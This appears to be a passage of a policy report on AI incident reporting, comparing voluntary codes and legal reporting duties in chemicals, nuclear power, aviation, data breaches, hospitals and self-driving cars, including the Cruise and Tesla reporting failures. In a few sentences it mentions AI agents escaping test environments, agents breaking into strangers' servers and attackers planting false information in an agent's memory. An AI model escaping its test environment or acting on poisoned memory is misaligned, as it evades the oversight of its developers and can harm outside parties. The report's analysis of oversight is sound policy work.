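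For 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring after release that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. They found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 applied. They found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of cases, mostly after the harm had occurred.

Hardly any of the 77.1% of incidents that the paper classes as non-compliant can have breached Articles 72 and 73, because no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Even after that date, many similar incidents would fall outside the Act because they happen in other parts of the world, involve other kinds of system or cause too little harm. The NIST framework is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law. Of the three texts, only the GDPR was binding throughout the period. Mumtaz and colleagues judged that it applied to 219 of the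 incidents, but for 92.2% of those they found too little evidence to say whether anyone had complied.

Even if every duty had been in force, a lack of public evidence would prove little. California's law and the AI Act both allow regulators to keep a company's report confidential. A news story about a faulty hiring tool is unlikely to discuss the developer's monitoring procedures, however good they are. A keyword search may also miss a withdrawal described in unexpected words.

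Mumtaz and colleagues say that their method does not replace a legal ruling. They leave a comparison with expert judgements to future research, and it could change the figures. In a pilot test in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), AI models were substantially worse at assigning the AI Act's risk levels than at sorting incidents by type of risk, until researchers refined the prompts.

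In the paper, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. The comparison is partly circular, which weakens it as evidence for internal monitoring. The researchers used how an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so a company that found its own incident had already partly met the test.

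### What the public databases leave out

The figure of 24 out of 480 also reflects how incidents get into public databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts submissions, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media. An incident therefore usually appears only if somebody outside the company noticed it, realised AI was involved and reported it to a journalist or a database.

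Many harms fail one of these conditions. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may not know that the employer used AI, let alone that it treated her unfairly. A near miss inside a company has no victim to complain about it. But a bizarre answer from a famous chatbot is easy to notice and makes a good story, so the databases probably contain too many of those. Some of the alleged harms in the AI Incident Database may also not have happened.

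A database of public incidents can greatly understate the share that AI companies detect themselves. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies have 1,000 incidents in a year and detect half of them before anyone else does. If 5% of the incidents that companies detect become public, along with 95% of those that outsiders detect, the database will contain 25 incidents that companies detected and 475 that outsiders detected. Companies will appear to have detected 5% of their incidents when they detected 50%.

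Nobody knows the real proportions, but automated monitors caught most of the incidents in the study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Those incidents were operational problems, which are easier for software to detect than unfair decisions or bad advice.

Trends in the databases are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI systems may have failed more often, more people may have used them, or journalists and contributors may have paid more attention. There is also no agreed way of counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring fault, or one that harms people in many places at once, is one incident or many.

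No audit can yet measure how many incidents companies know about but do not disclose. California's annual summaries will cover only reported incidents. Employees could reveal unreported ones, but only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, had published a whistleblowing policy. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which could help if auditors are allowed to search a developer's logs and compare them with the reports it filed.

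A regulator could also compare reports from two independent sources, such as victims and developers. If victims reported 40 intrusions by AI agents and developers had separately reported ten of them, developers would appear to report about a quarter of the intrusions that victims notice. The regulator would still have to find out whether the developers had concealed the other 30 or never detected them. The comparison would also miss any intrusion that the victim had not noticed.

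## What other industries show about codes and duties

Other industries have had voluntary codes and reporting duties for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. Chemical companies tried a code without penalties. Nuclear operators share event reports privately, and a regulator oversees the operators. Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, and data breach laws require reports from firms that have a strong motive to hide breaches. Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how much harm reporting systems miss.

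### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American polls in that decade showed falling trust in the chemical industry, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

The code contains more than 100 management practices, including ones for preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. It requires companies to reduce their waste but doesn't set an amount. In the code's first decade, members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that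 persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

The standard test of the code is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must by law report to the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

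Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. That slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the code did not help than that it did harm. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the non-members were the ones that began improving faster after 1990.

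King and Lenox suggest that a code can work as a "smoke screen", because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. An AI code could have the same effect, since outsiders can't tell a Frontier Model Forum member that sends warnings promptly from one that sends hardly any.

Later research on the code is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped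 to 0.66 accidents prevented a year per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of roughly 15% from the same starting point. Both methods indicate fewer accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

One plausible reason a code would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, codes work best on harm that companies already want to prevent. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files causes harm of that kind, since the customer may leave. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers is closer to pollution, because the harm falls mostly on someone outside the business.

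The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King had argued for such checks, and in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) he writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to verify compliance. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which compared members and non-members before and after the change at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

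These studies measured pollution and accidents, not reporting, so they are only indirect evidence about codes for AI incidents. They still give some reason to be cautious about the external audits in the White House accord, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for incidents even if the procedure doesn't prevent any.

### Nuclear power: a private scheme with a regulator behind it

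After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. INPO has no legal authority over them, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

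News of a fault at one plant reaches the others through both organisations:

1. The operator reports the event to the NRC. The law requires this for events such as shutdowns and departures from the plant's technical specifications, and the public can read these reports.
2. INPO reviews events from all the plants and picks out the significant ones.
3. If the same thing could happen elsewhere, INPO sends a confidential report to the industry. These reports now have four levels, and INPO's chief executive releases the two highest.
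4. INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years. Among other things they assess how it uses experience from operations. They rate the plant from 1 to 5 and give the result to the utility's chief executive.

The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, describes the visits and the levels of report. INPO also monitors data from every plant between visits and steps in when it sees signs of decline.

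INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, sometimes warned plants about a problem before the NRC, the federal regulator, did. In February 1990 the NRC's staff were drafting a notice about a type of relief valve that three plants had set incorrectly, but they dropped it because INPO's warning came out first. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit by Congress's investigative office, GAO, counted about 12 such cases in two years, during which the NRC issued about 180 notices. INPO's reports are confidential, so the plants received these warnings but the public did not. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

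Utilities take part in a scheme this intrusive partly because every operator expects to suffer if any one of them has a serious accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) gives the example of the Fukushima accident in Japan, which stopped an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to close its plants. Reliability also saves money, since INPO says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. And utilities have less to fear from helping each other than most companies do, because regulation limits competition between them.

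Insurance adds pressure to meet INPO's standards. Insurers refer to the standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. INPO also has close links with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, who share its losses.

The NRC's power to revoke a licence backs up this system. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO got two top executives at a plant's owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. At the time of the GAO audit, the NRC's inspectors also had to read INPO's evaluations and make sure that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue in them. So although a utility could be frank with INPO, it could not keep such an issue from the NRC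 by disclosing it only to INPO.

The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every utility is a member and there is no comparison group. The accident that led to INPO also changed what regulators and the public expected of nuclear plants, which makes the institute's own contribution hard to isolate. Camacho cites 1998 modelling by MIT researchers that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

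The arrangement is now under some strain. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, and several others gave no clear answer. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, which its chairman justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is fair for existing plants but does not cover new companies that stay outside INPO. AI already has a similar gap, since xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

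### Aviation: two channels for different events

American airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates significant accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. NASA's voluntary system collects what these channels would miss, such as hazards and mistakes that caused no harm. It has averaged over 40,000 reports a year.

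The FAA will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record the violation and act on evidence from other sources. Pilots therefore cannot avoid penalties for a deliberate violation by reporting it, which probably makes the protection easier for the public to accept.

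European law goes further by also protecting people who are required to report. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Their employer must then notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. If there is a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and final results normally within three months. People can report anything else voluntarily. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk.

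Aviation incident reports usually come from individuals describing their own work, whereas AI codes and laws mostly expect the company to report. An engineer at an AI developer may know about an incident that the company's lawyers have decided not to classify as one. California's whistleblower protection covers part of this gap, but an employee who uses it is accusing somebody, unlike a pilot who describes a mistake to NASA.

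Overlap between channels seems to help. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants and technicians. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper cites a study which estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife were reported to the FAA. One main system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone accounted for 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. However, a bird strike is much easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot.

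The system is hard to copy. Few railways joined the version designed for them, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim say the original succeeded partly because the FAA involved the industry early in its design. Labour unions also help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. If a regulator worked as closely with AI developers as the FAA does with airlines, critics might also say the industry had captured it.

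### Data breaches: what a duty does and where it leaks

Firms that lose customers' data would often prefer to keep it secret. In the early 2000s, American states began requiring firms to tell the people affected. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states before and after the laws took effect, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

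That effect is modest, which is plausible because thieves can get personal data in many other ways. Kesari (2023) found a larger effect, a 10.1% fall in complaints, when states also required firms to report to the attorney general. The two figures come from different methods and periods, so the gap does not prove that telling an official works better than telling customers. Both rely on complaints by consumers, who seldom know how a thief got their details.

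Kesari's other result, which Wei and Heim also report, is more useful for drafting AI laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data because a thief should not be able to read it. Companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Changing a few words in a definition had about as large an effect as the reporting duty itself. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, since it does not require companies to report most AI escapes that hurt nobody.

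Carmakers have exploited vague wording in much the same way. When the American road safety regulator left unclear which documents about defects they had to hand over, they denied that the defects existed or affected safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the defect it had disputed.

Research cited by Wei and Heim suggests that fear of lawsuits may also lead firms to deliberately keep fewer records if a court could later see them. Rules on what to record are therefore probably as important for AI as rules on what to report.

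The United States relied for years on voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats and attacks. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) describe how organisations struggled to find reliable information and were unsure what they could lawfully share. The government then moved towards legal duties, with different deadlines for different industries. Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours, and credit unions within 72. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for reports within 72 hours of a substantial incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment.

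The drawback has been duplication. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlapped. AI companies would have a legitimate complaint if the same thing happened to them, particularly in the first hours of an incident, when the people filling in the forms would also be trying to contain it.

### Hospitals: harm that nobody reports

In a 2012 report, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured 14% of the events in which care harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Reviewers identified these events from the medical records of a sample of patients, and the inspector general then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them internally. Staff often had not realised that what happened counted as reportable harm.

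A second report that year examined the reporting systems that some states require hospitals to use. Of every 100 harmful events nationally, about 12 met a state's reporting requirements, and hospitals had reported one. Most of the reportable events that hospitals did not report to the state were also missing from their internal systems. The inspector general concluded that hospitals were mainly failing to identify events rather than hiding ones they knew about.

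This is the most sobering result in the comparison because it concerns a legal duty. The duty's narrow definition excluded most of the harm, and poor detection missed most of the rest. Penalties for concealment would have done little to fix either problem. AI developers can search their agents' logs automatically, which is easier than reviewing a patient's notes, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they know to look for.

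Compulsory systems can still collect far more reports than voluntary ones. Dixon and Frase compare one of each that covered New York hospitals over roughly the same years. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system, run by a body that accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state. The ratio of more than 60 to one overstates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system is limited to events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But this difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

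Low participation is also a problem. A federal programme that collects voluntary reports had 103 registered providers in a country with 6,129 hospitals. The agency in charge says its database cannot be used to work out how common any kind of event is.

Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with preventing harm. The state used the reports to write new procedures in 2001 to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Numbers this small could easily change that much by chance. The case still illustrates the purpose of reporting, since someone analysed the reports and sent instructions back to the hospitals.

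Stronger legal protection for reports might encourage more reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. However, the survey relied on physicians' predictions of their own behaviour, and protection cannot lead to reports of events that nobody recognised.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim draw on this kind of experience to build a framework for designing an AI reporting system. Besides the industries already mentioned, their nine case studies cover pesticides, pharmaceuticals, dams, rail and workplace safety. The framework describes any reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for NASA's system and California's SB 53.

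| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Aviation workers to an agency that does not regulate them | Developers and the public to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
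| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of safety lessons | Anonymised yearly summary; possible regulatory action |

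Learning and accountability call for different designs, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may have to build more than one system. They add that regulators may have a reason not to seek reports that could make them look bad.

Pesticides may be the closest match for AI's long supply chains. The chemicals can harm the farm worker who sprays them or someone who eats the crop much later, so no single group sees most of the incidents. Reports come from workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments, among others. When an AI model is built into hundreds of products, no single group sees most of its incidents either.

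The framework is a good checklist, but it does not test what works. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, which leaves out those where reporting failed or never began. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they say other methods might serve the same goals better.

### CSET's proposal to combine three kinds of report

Dixon and Frase would not choose between codes and duties at all. They propose three channels:

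- **Compulsory reports.** Companies must report defined incidents promptly, usually to a government agency.
- **Voluntary reports.** Companies and individuals can report events outside the legal definition, with clear guidance on how to do so.
- **Citizen reports.** The public, journalists and watchdog organisations can report harm they have suffered or noticed.

Compulsory reports, voluntary reports and customer complaints are each supposed to catch incidents that the others miss. Suppose an AI agent at a bank wrongly closes a thousand accounts. A compulsory rule might not cover this, because nobody died and nothing was damaged. The developer could report it voluntarily but might not know it happened. The customers know, but each sees only one closed account, so somebody has to put their complaints together.

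American states altered the same voluntary list of serious hospital events in different ways, which made national totals nearly impossible to compile. Dixon and Frase therefore want every AI incident report to include a common minimum set of information. They also propose an independent agency, modelled on the transport safety board, to investigate significant AI incidents. They suggest recording devices like those on aircraft, which might save a snapshot of the model's technical data when something goes wrong.

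In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also support adverse event reporting. They say existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new AI-specific powers. For example, a report about a medical chatbot could go to a health regulator.

The three channels would need careful design. Voluntary reports would probably have to go to a different office from the one that enforces the compulsory rule. Citizen reports could overwhelm a small office with complaints about merely annoying products. Dixon and Frase left the detailed design to later work, including which incidents companies must report. The hospital and data breach duties became much less effective because of how they settled that question.

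### How well the comparison fits AI

The small number of frontier developers favours a body like INPO, whose staff could visit every developer and get to know its systems. It also weakens the kind of confidentiality that NASA offers. A report of a runway mistake could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report of an agent escaping from a particular kind of test might point to one of three or four companies, even with the name removed.

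AI developers also lack much of what makes INPO work. They compete hard, and in the United States they need no operating licence that a regulator could revoke. A mutual insurer could give them a direct stake in each other's safety, although it would have to set premiums with very little data on past losses. For now, the American AI codes look more like Responsible Care in its early years than like INPO.

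AI products change much faster than reactors or aircraft. INPO's warning about relief valves was useful because many plants had similar valves and would keep them for years. A warning about one model's behaviour may be out of date a few months later, when its successor comes out. Lessons about methods, such as how an agent got out of a test environment, should last longer because developers build similar environments. AI faults may also be harder to fix. Engineers can replace a valve and can often patch a security hole, but they may have to retrain a model to remove a bad tendency.

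AI agents add a difficulty that few other industries face. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that an agent combines tools, data and other programs while it runs, so the conditions that caused an incident may never have existed during testing. Investigators need a record of the agent's whole sequence of steps. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory and nobody notices until the following year.

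The most serious difference may be that AI has no agreed measure of harm. King and Lenox could add up emissions of 246 chemicals because the government had set weights for them, treating one pound of a highly toxic substance as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one. Nobody has weights for comparing a wrongly rejected job application with a stolen database. AI also has no obvious equivalent of accidents per 100 plants, since counting incidents per user, per task or per model could give different trends.

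King and Lenox also had data on companies that never joined the code, because the law required all plants above a certain size to report the same emissions. They write that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI is currently one of those industries, so a voluntary AI code could fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution, without anyone being able to prove it.

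## Automated vehicles, where a legal duty replaced voluntary reports

American regulators have tried both voluntary and mandatory reporting for self-driving cars. From 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety, invited companies to publish information about their self-driving cars, and in 2021 it ordered them to report crashes.

The order covers two technologies. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

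### Self-assessments and AV TEST

NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 safety topics, including cybersecurity and how a vehicle should behave right after a crash, and encouraged companies to publish an account of their work on each. By early 2019, 12 companies had done so, according to NHTSA, among them General Motors, Uber and Waymo. In 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, including Apple, which has given up its car project. The agency now expects 67 companies a year to report crashes of automated driving systems, more than twice as many as the voluntary index lists.

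A company could cover all 12 topics without saying how many crashes its cars had been in. NHTSA did not approve or endorse the documents.

In June 2020 the agency added AV TEST, a programme that invited companies to submit data on their road tests for a public website. Nine companies and eight states took part at the start. The website showed where companies were testing and what kinds of vehicle they used, but it did not collect crash reports. Safety advocates predicted that a voluntary programme would produce little useful data.

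Some reporting was already mandatory in this period. California required companies testing automated vehicles there to report crashes, miles driven and how often human drivers took over. Federal rules made carmakers report some deaths and injuries, but only every three months. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), carmakers had to report a death only if someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. Regulators therefore could not tell from these reports which crashes involved AI.

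### The Standing General Order

The order, Standing General Order 2021-01, applies to the carmakers, developers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. That window covers crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel, or the system hands back control, just before impact.

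NHTSA has loosened the deadlines twice. The first change gave companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

| Event | From 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days |
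| Air bag goes off | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs towing | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
| Other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with an exemption for some minor crashes |
| No crashes that month | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |

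The time allowed for reporting starts when the company has "notice" of a crash. Under the order, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it or disagrees with it. A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements. The frontier AI laws depend much more on such judgements, and nobody has yet found a trigger for reporting an AI agent's misbehaviour that is as objective as an air bag deploying.

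In 2025, companies that broke the order could in theory be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Why NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline

The 2025 changes were part of a wider effort to help the industry. NHTSA's chief counsel said they would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

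The agency also had practical reasons. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet a one-day deadline, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also says that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. This is some evidence for voluntary reporting, though those companies also knew that a compulsory report was due. NHTSA's slow follow-up suggests that lawmakers should set a deadline in hours for AI incidents only if someone at the authority will act on the report within hours.

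Ending the monthly confirmation reduced paperwork, but when a company files nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether it had no crashes, missed them or hid them. Under the earlier requirement, a company that falsely confirmed it had no crashes was making a false statement to a regulator.

The order was once due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced plans to propose a permanent rule before then, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. In May 2026 the agency kept the order unchanged and was still planning the permanent rule. Most of the 14 comments it had received supported continuing the order. In one of them, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

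### Reports, investigations and recalls

NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial reports a year under the current rules, 3,700 on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours to prepare. The labour costs companies about $2.4 million a year in total, or roughly $22,000 each on average. An analyst at the agency can screen most reports in about 15 minutes. The reporting duty has not been a heavy burden on the industry, though reports on AI agents would probably take longer because someone has to reconstruct what the agent did.

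The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how FSD performs in glare and other conditions that impair its cameras, after Tesla reported four crashes in such conditions under the order. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, and added six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA's opening summary for a separate investigation of traffic violations, opened in 2025, also cites reports made under the order.

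The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. The next day the company began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see well. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The report may not have caused the update, since whatever made Tesla file it could also have alerted its engineers. But if the two were connected, the delay in reporting may also have delayed the start of work on a fix by seven months.

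Recalls are harder to trace to the order because investigators also use complaints, news stories and police reports. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis after NHTSA investigated collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. The agency had learned of some of those collisions through the order.

### What is wrong with the data

The order does not require companies to say how far their cars have driven. If one company's cars crash 100 times in 50 million miles and another's crash 20 times in two million, the second company has five times as many crashes per mile, but the first looks worse to anyone who has only the reports. NHTSA replies that the order is an early warning system and was not designed for comparing companies, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation.

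Uneven detection distorts the comparison further. Some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, or may not learn that driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes. By August 2025 Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order. Tesla has many well-connected cars on the road, so these figures do not show how safe its system is, either on its own or compared with others.

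Before 2025, several companies often had to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion, so it now generally requires only one report. Some double counting remains where the agency cannot match reports to the same crash. Companies have also misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, which makes the order much more open than California's law on frontier AI. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter that only Tesla regularly redacts crash details this way (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators overstate the point when they ask why Tesla may redact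 "all details", since most fields remain public, but the description is often what a researcher most needs.

The order also leaves out near misses, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without causing a crash. The senators wanted companies to report sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles, but NHTSA had already declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

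### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its one-day and ten-day reports, but neither mentioned the dragging. In the consent order that settled the case, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both. The agency discovered the omission after requesting video of the crash from Cruise and watching it, according to its announcement of the settlement. Cruise disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group. When the company later reviewed its other reports, it had to add details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

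The penalties came from several authorities:

- California's motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's licence to operate without human drivers, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide. It recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- California's utilities commission fined it $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty almost a year after the crash and required a plan for better compliance and two years of additional reports.
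- Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement that deferred prosecution, according to Claims Journal (2024).

The fines total about $2.1 million. The injured woman received a settlement that SFist (2024) put at $8 million to $12 million. Losing its licence probably hurt Cruise more than the fines and settlement combined, and American frontier AI developers have no such licence.

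Because of the duty, NHTSA heard about the crash quickly and knew what to ask for, but the report was still not honest. The truth came out because a camera had recorded the crash and the regulator demanded the footage. The equivalent for an AI agent would be its logs, and a regulator would need the power to demand them. An incident involving an AI agent may also have no witnesses, whereas this crash happened at a busy junction.

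This failure happened even though General Motors was on the list of companies with voluntary self-assessments, whose topics included what a vehicle should do after a crash.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports concerned crashes that had happened months earlier (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Some of the reports had arrived in a batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

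NHTSA followed up with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 120 possibly late reports, including one about a crash in the FSD visibility investigation. The agency asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, which systems had failed and whether customers had complained of crashes that the company never reported. Two weeks later, NHTSA revised the letter to also ask why Tesla had not reported a crash that the company had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver and that, according to a newspaper headline, killed four people.

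A company cannot report a crash it does not know about, so a late report is not automatically a violation. But the order counts information received "from any internal or external source and in any form", so NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice once the data reached its servers, even if nobody had looked at it. The same question would arise if an AI developer's logs recorded an escape and nobody read them. The developer would have a better defence under a law like California's, whose deadline starts only on discovery.

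Tesla also told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. A regulator can list late reports once they arrive, but it needs other sources to find missing ones. NHTSA's sources include police reports, news stories and complaints.

### Waymo's voluntary data

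Waymo publishes the mileage that the order lacks. Its safety website gives the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, the number of crashes at different levels of severity, and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In a 2025 study, Kusano and other Waymo researchers made this comparison over 56.7 million driverless miles and found far fewer injury crashes than estimated for human drivers.

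The crash counts come largely from reports that Waymo must file under the order, so outsiders can check them against NHTSA's files. This makes the voluntary data much more credible. Waymo still chooses the benchmark, however, and a company with worse results would have less reason to publish them.

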